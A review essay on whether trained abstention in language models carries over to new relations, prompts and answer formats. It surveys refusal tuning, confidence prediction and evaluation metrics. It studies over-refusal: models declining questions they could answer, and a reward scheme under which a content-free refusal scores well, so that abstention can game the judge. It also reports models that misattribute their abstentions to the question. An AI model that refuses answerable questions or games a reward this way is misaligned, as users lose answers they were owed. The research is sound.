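# Does Trained Abstention in Language Models Carry Over to New Kinds of Questions?

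## What abstention training is and how its transfer is measured

Abstention training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline a question when it doesn't know the answer, usually by saying "I don't know". Developers use it to reduce hallucinations, which are answers that are false or have no basis in what the model knows. They can train on only a small sample of the questions people will ask, so much of the method's value depends on how well the behaviour carries over to other questions.

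In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary chat models with questions about invented names. To the question "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?", one recorded reply was "Golan Vekstein". Neither the company nor the person exists. Would training the model to say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthplace have changed that reply?

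The training examples cannot show which rule the model has learned. A thousand questions about the births of people with unfamiliar names, each answered "I don't know", fit both "decline whenever you lack the fact" and "decline when a question about birth contains an odd surname". Only a different kind of question, like the one about Dalete Systems, can distinguish the two rules.

### Facts, relations and missing answers

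Many experiments in this area build their questions from triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Science of Mind, founded by, Ernest Holmes). The relation is the kind of fact, and a template such as "Who founded [E]?" turns every triple with that relation into a question. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took such questions from a dataset built on the public database Wikidata. They trained on 12 relations, among them "Where was [E] born?", and kept 7 more for testing only, among them "Who founded [E]?". A held-out relation is one that appears in the test but in none of the abstention examples. Subjects also have an entity type, such as person, company or star.

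A model can lack an answer for two reasons. The question may be unknown, meaning that it has an answer the model does not know. Or it may be unanswerable for any model, because it rests on a false premise, omits essential information or breaks a formal rule. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug from the milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

The Dalete Systems question is strictly unanswerable, since the company has no chief executive to name. Lu and colleagues use such questions as a stand-in for ones whose answers a model doesn't know. They assembled 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations from fixed lists of name parts, searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for accidental matches, and found none for 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts. This saves the experimenter from having to find out what a model knows, but it may skew the results. Gekhman and colleagues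 decided against using made-up facts, partly because when a model doesn't know a real fact, it has usually still heard of the subject. It may have heard of Barack Obama, for example, but not know where he was born. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of non-existent concepts, says it is still unclear whether behaviour on artificial concepts indicates how models treat rare real ones.

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, put the distinction into a formula. For a question x and a draft answer y, the system should abstain if

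a(x) < θₐ, or c(x, y) < θ_c, or h(x, y) < θₕ.

Here a measures whether the question has an answer, c measures the model's confidence in its draft, h measures how well the exchange fits human values, and each θ is a threshold set by the designer. The condition on h produces safety refusals, where a model declines a request as harmful or forbidden. From here on, abstention means declining to answer out of ignorance, which the conditions on a and c cover. These two conditions are separate because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know.

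### How a model learns to abstain

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge this way. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make target replies to a set of prompts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward replies more likely. How "I don't know" is rewarded compared with a wrong guess therefore affects how often the model says it.

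Refusal tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which the target response to questions the model doesn't know is an abstention. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version on Google's PaLM 2-S, using training questions of which half were unknown to the model. When trained on the true answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When trained to respond "I don't know" to the unknown half, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36. This experiment tested the model on the same relations it was trained on, and the seven held-out relations were used in a different experiment, so the improvement isn't evidence of transfer.

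"Unknown" always means unknown to a given model, so researchers must test the model before they can build the training set. The method that needs the least compute is to ask each question once and label it unknown if the reply doesn't match the true answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used this method in an early and influential recipe. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting labels are noisy, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a right answer in the wrong format counts as ignorance.

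Sampling more answers to each question makes the label more reliable. Gekhman and colleagues drew 170 answers to each question and labelled it unknown only if none of them was right. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) uses ten answers, and labels a question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. An and colleagues test a stricter rule as a variant, keeping a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong.

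The share of questions these rules label unknown varies widely by relation. In the training data of Gekhman and colleagues, 4,170 of 7,921 birthplace questions were labeled unknown, compared with 364 of 7,890 questions about which country something is in. The model probably does know countries better, but there are also few countries to choose from, so 170 tries will sometimes include the right one by chance. Questions the model can't answer may therefore be labeled unknown less often for some relations than for others, which complicates comparisons of abstention across relations.

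It is also possible to label without any true answers. Zhang and colleagues offer a second method that asks each question ten times and measures how far the replies agree, using the entropy

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of replies that give answer j. Ten identical replies yield 0 and ten different ones yield about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest u become the uncertain set. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a cheaper signal, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer, and trains the model to abstain on the lowest-scoring questions. The weak spot is a confident error. A false belief that the model holds firmly passes as knowledge, and since this recipe uses the model's own answers as targets for the rest, the model then trains on its mistake.

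Labels for unanswerable questions come from how the questions were constructed, and they are sometimes wrong too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, is the broadest test used here. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that a screen of AbstentionBench's labels found 17.2% suspicious in one subset and 11.1% in another. Some were open-ended questions that deserved a discussion but were labeled "abstain", so a model loses points for responding sensibly.

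### Ways a test can differ from training

"Generalisation" covers several separate changes between the training questions and the test:

- New entities under a trained relation. The model trained on some people's birthplaces and the test asks for other people's. The held-out facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) are of this kind, since they come from the same relations as the training facts.
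- New entity types, with companies or stars in place of people. This usually brings a new relation along with it, because companies have no birthplaces, though a template like "Where is [E] located?" can take a village or a firm.
- New relations, as in the step from "Where was [E] born?" to "Who founded [E]?".
- New wordings. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left that instruction out, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.
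- New answer formats, such as a multiple-choice list or an added "Unknown" option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding this option to logic problems cut accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%. In 40.6% of the cases of excess abstention, the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct label.
- New reasons for having no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six: nobody has settled the answer, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intent is unclear. UnknownBench, the test set used in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), has false premises, invented concepts, and ordinary questions with some nouns swapped for invented ones.

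The Dalete Systems question differs from the birthplace training questions in at least four of these respects: the entity, its type, the relation and the reason there is no answer. If the model fails on it, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

Success under one change also does not predict success under another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on things the model associates with the subject from those that do not. After refusal tuning on 1,000 examples without such associations, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. Training on examples with the associations generalised poorly, even to new questions of the same kind. So even when the relation and wording stay fixed, the outcome can depend on which kind of hallucination the training examples contain.

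### Scoring abstention

Researchers define abstention differently. If a model replies, "I am not sure, but his name might be John," Lu and colleagues count the reply as a hallucination because it contains a specific guess, however hedged. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, so they could count the same reply as an abstention. Rates from the two benchmarks can't be compared without rescoring.

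The main measure here is the refusal gap, which is the abstention rate on unknown or unanswerable questions minus the abstention rate on questions the model can answer. Over-refusal is abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly. Studies often report the gap alongside coverage, the share of all questions that the model answers, and accuracy on answered questions, the share of those answers that are right.

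The following example uses invented numbers. Each test has 100 unknown and 100 known questions, and whenever a model answers, it gets the known ones right and the unknown ones wrong.

| Model and test | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known | Refusal gap | Coverage | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, trained relations | 90 | 10 | 80 points | 50% | 90% |
| First model, held-out relations | 40 | 8 | 32 points | 76% | 61% |
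| Second model, held-out relations | 90 | 85 | 5 points | 12.5% | 60% |

On held-out relations, the first model abstains on 40 unknown questions and the second on 90. The second also abstains on 85 questions it could have answered, and the 5-point gap between its two abstention rates is within what chance would produce with samples this small (the 95% margin is about 9 points either way). The second model abstains often, but there is little sign that it abstains more on questions it can't answer. Accuracy on answered questions doesn't reveal this problem, since the first model scores 61% and the second 60%, even though the first answers six times as many questions.

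Current models show the same reversal. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both let the model abstain. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51.0% of the questions without a right option and 48.5% of those with one, a gap of 2.5 points that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained less often on the questions without a right option, at 46.9%, but its gap was larger, at 10.8 points, because its rate fell to 36.1% when the right option was present. ChatGPT Astra had the highest rates, 74.1% and 63.0%, and a gap of 11.1 points.

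Those are not quite refusal gaps in the sense above, because Wilcox and colleagues did not sort the questions by what each model knew. Some of Astra's 63.0% may reflect real ignorance of Arctic science. To measure over-refusal properly, a tester must find out what the model would have answered. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this by putting the refused questions to the model again under a prompt that requires an answer. They also note that a prompt urging caution raises the refusal rate without improving the model's judgement of which questions to refuse.

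A low gap can likewise mislead. Perhaps the second model in the table does have less confidence in the unknown questions than in the known ones, and simply demands so much confidence that it declines nearly everything. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can detect this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown question gets a higher abstention score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. If the only score is the yes-or-no decision to abstain, AUROC follows directly from the gap:

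AUROC = (1 + refusal gap) / 2.

With the gap written as a fraction, the AUROCs for the three rows of the table are 0.90, 0.66 and 0.525. A graded score, such as the model's confidence, can give a much higher AUROC for the same model. In that case, the problem is the threshold, and moving it would help. If the graded score's AUROC is also near 0.5, no threshold will help.

A test of transfer also needs a measurement from before the training, because chat models already abstain on some questions when they are released. If the first model had a gap of 30 points on the held-out relations before it was trained on birthplaces, its gap of 32 points afterwards would show almost no transfer. If it had started from zero, the same 32 points would show partial transfer.

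## The case that abstention is a general skill

The case for transfer is that even before abstention training, a language model may have an internal estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly. If the same estimate covers birthplaces, chief executives and melting points, fine-tuning only needs to link a low estimate to the words "I don't know". The kind of fact in the training examples would then hardly matter, and a model trained to decline questions about unfamiliar people's birthplaces would also decline to name the head of Dalete Systems.

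### R-Tuning and the "meta-skill"

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that abstention is a general skill, using small models that are now long out of date. Their method, R-Tuning, sorts the training questions by whether the model answered each one correctly on a single try. It then fine-tunes the model on text containing each question, the correct answer and a fixed follow-up: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text ends with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't.

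At test time, the model writes an answer, and the experimenters add the same follow-up and the words "I am". They then measure the probability the model assigns to "sure" as the next word and combine it with the probability of the answer to get a confidence score. This version always produces an answer, so someone still has to discard the unsure ones. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know", which is refusal tuning in the strict sense.

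To test transfer, they used ParaRel, a collection of facts such as Georgi Parvanov's citizenship and the location of Lion Air's headquarters. They trained on the first 15 of its 31 "domains" and held out the last 16. They don't define "domain", but the domains are almost certainly relations. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built ParaRel from 38 relations in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), and 31 of those allow only one right object per subject. That makes this an early test on held-out relations, with 5,575 training questions and 13,974 held-out ones. The held-out relations may not have been very new, though, because many of their questions probably had the same type of answer as the training questions. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) groups ParaRel's relations by answer type, and only four types (languages, places, companies and jobs) have a group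 of their own.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They scored confidence by average precision, which is high when the model's most confident answers are right.

| Test | Training | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained relations | R-Tuning | 93.23 | 93.64 | 94.44 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.89 | 93.32 | 94.00 |
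| ParaRel, held-out relations | R-Tuning | 69.41 | 74.61 | 77.30 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.42 | 78.08 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, held-out subjects | R-Tuning | 24.75 | 68.69 | 77.41 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.08 | 66.38 | 67.38 |

The results on held-out relations are mixed, and they are weak evidence that abstention is a general skill. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by one point with the smallest model and lost by three and a half with the middle one. It won by 13 points with the largest, but mostly because ordinary fine-tuning did so badly at that size. R-Tuning scored 77.30 with 13 billion parameters, which is below the 78.08 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with 7 billion.

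Average precision is also an awkward measure for this purpose, because it rewards a model for being right whether or not it can tell when it is right. To compute it, rank the answers from most to least confident and take

AP = (1/m) Σ P(kᵢ),

where m is the number of right answers, kᵢ is the rank of the i-th right answer, and P(k) is the share of the top k answers that are right. Suppose one model gets 80% of its answers right and assigns confidence at random. Its average precision is about 80. Suppose another gets only four answers out of ten right, but ranks all four above every wrong answer except one. It can tell its right answers from its wrong ones far better, yet it scores (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4, or about 68.

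After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 63.7% of ParaRel questions correctly on trained relations and 43.4% on held-out ones. So the fall in average precision from the nineties to the seventies doesn't necessarily mean that the model was worse at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

### The refusal gap on held-out relations

The variant that replaces answers with "It is impossible to know" allows a more direct measurement. Zhang and colleagues report what share of questions each tuned model answered, and how often the original, untuned model was right on those questions and on the whole test. If a known question is one that the original model gets right, these figures determine the refusal gap. On held-out relations, the original LLaMA-13B got 34.48% of all questions right. The tuned version answered 30.16% of the questions, and the original was right on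 68.99% of those. The tuned model thus answered

0.3016 × 0.6899 / 0.3448 ≈ 60%

of the known questions and abstained on the other 40%. The same calculation gives 86% abstention on unknown questions.

| Model | ParaRel relations | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Trained | 80.0% | 11.9% | 68.1 points |
| | Held-out | 68.9% | 36.8% | 32.1 points |
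| LLaMA-7B | Trained | 80.3% | 15.7% | 64.6 points |
| | Held-out | 84.2% | 48.6% | 35.6 points |
| LLaMA-13B | Trained | 83.8% | 16.8% | 67.0 points |
| | Held-out | 85.7% | 39.7% | 46.0 points |

This is better evidence for the general-skill view than the average precision scores. Between half and two-thirds of the gap remains after the change of relation, and most of what remains probably comes from the training, since the untuned models seldom declined a question. The gap shrinks mostly because the models decline more questions they could answer. The two larger models abstain on unknown questions about as often as before the change, but they also decline 40 to 49% of questions that the original model could answer.

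The gap could also reflect differences in difficulty among the 16 relations pooled in the figures. A model that refused every question about the hard relations and answered every question about the easy ones would show a positive gap even if it had no ability to detect whether it had learned a particular fact.

On MMLU, the same calculation shows no loss. The gap for LLaMA-13B is about 25 points on trained subjects and 29 on held-out ones, and for LLaMA-7B it is 7 and 8. These gaps are small even on trained subjects, partly because a model choosing among four options gets some questions right by luck. Still, trained abstention seems to weaken little when the exam subject is new but the multiple-choice layout is unchanged.

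A separate worry is that the main version of R-Tuning used the same "Are you sure" question in training and testing. The question follows every answer, right or wrong, so it can't explain how the model ranks its answers. But the model may signal uncertainty only when it sees that question. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test with a different one, so their results don't show whether the model learned a general skill or a response to one format. The replacement variant has no follow-up question, though its test questions had the same short factual form as its training questions.

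### New tasks and unanswerable questions

Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task and grows stronger with training on several tasks. Their main evidence is a second experiment, in which they trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, the question-answering part of HaluEval. R-Tuning's average precision was 73.85, 77.17 and 80.36 on the three models, compared with 72.11, 76.22 and 75.73 for ordinary fine-tuning.

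The gain is under two points for two of the models, and the test is closer to the training data than it appears. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) drew these 10,000 questions in *HaluEval* at random from the training set of HotpotQA, one of the five datasets in the mixture. Zhang and colleagues trained on a random 10,000 of the roughly 100,000 questions in that set. Unless someone removed the duplicates, about a tenth of the test questions were also in the training data. Both datasets also include passages containing the relevant facts, so the model's confidence depends at least as much on its reading of them as on its memory.

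The differences were larger on unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats or how long a non-existent animal lives. Models refused between 87% and 99% of these after R-Tuning, compared with at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning, even with a prompt that allowed refusal. This looks like transfer to a new reason for refusing. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, because they used only the unanswerable questions from these datasets and left out 2,337 answerable ones that one of them contains. A high refusal rate alone isn't hard to get, since the replacement variant of LLaMA-7B declined 87% of held-out MMLU questions.

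They also called refusal an emergent ability, meaning one that appears as models grow. Kirichenko and colleagues later ran a much broader test and found that abstention does not improve with scale.

### A default for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a mechanism that could produce broad transfer. When a fine-tuning question is familiar, the model can learn to give the right answer by drawing on associations from pretraining. When the question is unfamiliar, it has little to draw on. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

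P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target response (or the reward function) for example i, and L is the loss. A single distribution P has to serve all of these examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P is simply the mix of target responses they contain. If every unfamiliar example has the target "I don't know", then "I don't know" becomes the default.

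They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing the targets of the unfamiliar training examples and keeping everything else fixed. In one experiment on MMLU, the right answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the targets for the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards that half-B, half-C split. On TriviaQA, a model trained with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions abstained more as familiarity fell. A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned to random questions, and its responses didn't vary with familiarity. So the effect depends on assigning the abstentions to questions that are unfamiliar to the model, not just on how many there are.

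Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the model drifted towards guessing in the first version and towards abstaining in the second.

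The formula has no term for the relation. Taken literally, it predicts that abstention learned on questions about birthplaces will carry over to questions about chief executives, provided the model treats the new questions as unfamiliar. It might also explain the over-refusal on held-out ParaRel relations, if a relation absent from fine-tuning makes even a known fact look less familiar. Kang and colleagues didn't test either prediction. They drew their test questions from the same datasets as the training questions to separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of an unusual prompt.

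The literal reading is probably too strong. When a model invents a birthplace, it names a place, and when asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, it produced a person's name, so its default guess evidently depends on the relation. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* supports this with its finding that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic plausible response, even when it has stored the fact. A model that ignores the subject is left with little of the question except the relation. Training on birthplaces could then make "I don't know" the default for birthplaces while leaving a plausible name as the default for company heads.

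The rest of the training data should matter too. If it includes true answers to obscure questions about companies, Kang's account implies that the model will tend to guess on such questions. This tendency seems able to spread between tasks, since Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar knowledge in instruction-tuning data makes models less truthful on tasks they haven't seen. That gives some reason to expect that abstention can spread too.

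### Predicting one's own knowledge

Both R-Tuning and Kang's mechanism need a signal of ignorance that works across different kinds of question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for one without teaching the model to abstain. They drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from a 52-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know", and tested it on tasks left out of the training.

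| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (guess the last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained only on trivia did better than chance on every other task, and larger models transferred better. Moving from trivia to these tasks is a much bigger change than moving from questions about birthplaces to questions about company founders. On three of the four new tasks, however, the predictor was weak at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. It scored high on the fourth, arithmetic, but that may be because hard sums are easy to recognise.

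The abstention threshold transferred less well than the predictor's ability to sort questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On LAMBADA the predictor gave nearly every question a low score, so a model that abstained below 50% would have declined most questions it could answer. Training on all four tasks fixed this and improved the sorting on GSM8K, which was still not in the training data. The version of R-Tuning that takes its labels from the model's own uncertainty was also less well calibrated on held-out relations, but it was overconfident. With LLaMA-13B, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 7 points on trained relations and 13 on held-out ones.

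One result is hard to explain as a memorised cue. A predictor was trained to estimate the probability that the model could answer a question, using only questions without accompanying text. Its estimate was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

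P(IK) could still be a measure of how hard a question is for anyone, which would be useful but wouldn't be self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data, using questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on those that only B could answer. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore reflects something about each model's own knowledge, but the differences of 5 to 7 points are small. Much of what transfers is probably an estimate of general difficulty, and Kadavath and colleagues claim only partial generalisation.

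### Support and doubts since 2025

More recent work further supports the premise that a model's confidence governs whether it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers and then gave it the option of abstaining. Confidence predicted abstention better than any other single factor tested. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. However, this result comes from a finished chat model, so it does not show whether a narrow round of fine-tuning would also make abstention depend on confidence.

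Two papers report transfer after abstention training. *UniKnow* (2025) trained several models to abstain. All except Qwen 2.5 showed much the same pattern of results on two unseen datasets, HotpotQA and the biomedical BioASQ, as on the training datasets. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning and tested models on questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that pretraining text rarely covers. It interprets the results as a sign that the policy transfers beyond its training domains. The models in that comparison abstained very little on MMLU questions, even when they should have.

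An outside test of such models was less encouraging. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three abstention-tuned models, including Abstain-R1, on 1,000 new questions that draw on both retrieved documents and the model's memory. All three abstained more than their original models and attempted fewer answerable questions. Tuning raised Trust-Align 7B's abstention rate from 57.0% to 89.7% on questions that called for abstention, but the tuned model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones, compared with at least 78.7% for the original. Its refusal gap was therefore about 32 points, down from at least about 36 before tuning. In this case, the model's tendency to abstain carried over to the new setting, but it did not get better at choosing when to abstain.

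Part of that problem may be a badly placed threshold, which more varied training can correct. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small probe on its internal activations to detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them. With 2,000 training examples from a single dataset, the probe declined 26.9% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test not used in training. With 2,000 examples split between two datasets, again excluding HellaSwag, the figure fell to 9.9%.

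## The case that models learn cues and formats

The opposing view is that training ties abstention to whatever accompanied it in the examples, such as an instruction, an answer option or a particular phrasing. A model might learn to decline questions about strangers' birthplaces and still name a chief executive for Dalete Systems, because the new prompt lacks the words that always came with "I don't know" in training. It might do this even if it has an internal estimate of whether it knows the answer.

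Many training recipes could teach models to rely on a cue or format. R-Tuning added the same "Are you sure" question to every example. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning with medical and maths prompts that all told the model to answer only if certain and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Because the instruction comes with every question, it can't show the model which ones to decline, but the model could still learn to decline only when the instruction is present. A test that keeps the instruction wouldn't reveal this.

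An instruction can also reveal what is wrong with a question. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares two instructions for multiple-choice questions. One tells the model to abstain if it is unsure, and the other tells it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. If a model abstains under the second instruction, that is weaker evidence that it would have noticed the problem without being told what to look for.

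### Removing the instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, tested this dependence directly in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when the test prompts left out the instruction to say "I don't know". They concluded that the model's ability to decline was closely tied to the instruction, and they advise developers to put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before every conversation.

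The format of the test prompts was familiar, since half of the training prompts had also lacked the instruction. This mixture didn't weaken the link between the instruction and abstention, though one might expect it to. The reason may be that reinforcement learning, the method used in the rest of the paper, can only reward replies that the model produces. If the model never wrote "I don't know" without being told to, training had no such reply to strengthen. On the prompts with the instruction, the model learned that abstaining can be rewarded. The instruction would then have been present on exactly those prompts where the model abstained.

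The result is striking, but Wang and colleagues describe the experiment in only a few sentences, without naming the model or giving the number of questions. They also give no score for the trained model with the instruction, or for the untrained model without it. If the untrained model also scored zero, the training merely failed to teach the model to abstain without the instruction. If it scored higher, the training removed some of the model's existing abstention, which would be more worrying.

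### How the same caution reached long answers

The same paper also reports that, after training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the questions from FActScore, a benchmark that asks for biographies, and MiMo-7B declined about 20%. Wang and colleagues say the caution the models learned on short answers generalised to long ones.

Both results can hold, because moving from trivia to biographies changes the length of the answer, while removing the instruction that allows abstention takes away a cue. A model that abstains only when given that instruction could still abstain on any task whose prompts include it. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the FActScore prompts included it.

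The biographies may not be a clean case of transfer anyway, because the training mix included long-form questions as well as short ones. For these, the reward was

f = f_claim − 0.2 p_format − 0.2 p_density,

where f_claim is 1 if the judge finds support for every claim in the reply and 0 otherwise, and the two penalties, each between 0 and 1, are for bad formatting and thin content. A reply that makes no claims has no unsupported ones, and the judge's instructions say that disclaimers need no support. So a well-formatted "I don't know" could apparently earn at least 0.8, while a long biography with one unsupported sentence earned nothing. Training may therefore have taught the model to abstain on long questions directly.

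The scoring had a similar feature, since it counted a refusal with no claims as correct. For Qwen3-4B, the share of FActScore responses without an error rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. If the model declined 30% of the questions, only about 14% of all questions got an error-free biography. That is still above 5.0%, and the share of individual claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%.

### Weak transfer with the instruction still in place

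Some models may need an instruction in order to abstain, but an older experiment suggests that an instruction isn't enough. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions it had already tried. The training target was the model's own answer if that had been right, and otherwise an apology for not having enough knowledge. Every example included an instruction to abstain if the model didn't have enough knowledge.

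This was one of the strongest existing methods they compared when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they trained on one dataset or model and tested on another, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%. Abstain accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained where its answer would have been wrong.

A large drop in abstain accuracy between datasets could mean that the tuned model learned cues specific to one dataset, but a simpler possibility is that it has a habit of abstaining too often or too rarely. One of the four datasets, Knowledge Crosswords, was so hard that most of its training targets were apologies, and the model tuned on it declined every question. Suppose such a model moves from a test where it would get 20% of the questions right if it answered to one where it would get 80% right. If it still declines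 everything, its abstain accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

### Adding an answer option

An answer option can also be a cue. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three small commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) answerable questions, with and without an extra "Unknown" option. Two of the datasets, FLD and FOLIO, ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The other four are multiple-choice exams with four options. The figures below are averages over the three models.

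| Dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention rate with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (true or false, artificial logic) | 72.3% | 43.4% | 50.1% |
| FOLIO (true or false, logic in plain language) | 86.4% | 75.5% | 19.0% |
| LogiQA (four options, logic) | 64.6% | 62.5% | 5.5% |
| MMLU (four options, general) | 85.1% | 84.8% | 1.9% |
| MedQA (four options, medicine) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 1.4% |
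| ARC (four options, science) | 97.0% | 96.9% | 0.5% |

Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern. LogiQA was much harder for the models than FOLIO, yet they abstained more than three times as often on FOLIO. Within FLD, abstention rises with the number of steps in the proof, but it can exceed 20% even on problems of one to three steps. Relabelling the true-or-false choices as A, B and C made little difference, so the letters don't explain the lower abstention on multiple-choice exams.

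The word "Unknown" hardly matters either. Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", and found no significant change. They then tried "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which mean nothing in this context, and abstention stayed within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown" in every combination of model and dataset. They argue that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention as well as to express real uncertainty.

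The results with random words are also some evidence against this view. To use "Cerulean" like this, a model has to infer that a third choice beside "true" and "false" probably means "neither", which takes more flexibility than repeating a memorised phrase. In one reply, a model called the word "a placeholder for uncertainty". That reading is sensible because both logic datasets have a third label for conclusions that the premises don't settle. Exam questions with four options rarely allow such a reading. The cue here seems to be the whole layout of the question, including the apparent purpose of the extra option.

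How many of the abstentions were mistakes? When Ling and colleagues took the option away again, the models answered about 66% of the abandoned questions correctly. Half of all blind guesses between true and false are right, so some of this was luck. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and α is the share it knows, then

0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2,

which gives α ≈ 0.32. About a third of the abstentions were on questions the model could really answer. The written reasoning is less reliable evidence of this. It reached the correct label in 40.6% of these cases, as noted earlier, but it reached the opposite label in 37.4%, and a difference that small could be chance. The models' own explanations are worse still. When asked why they had abstained, they blamed the question in at least 94.6% of cases.

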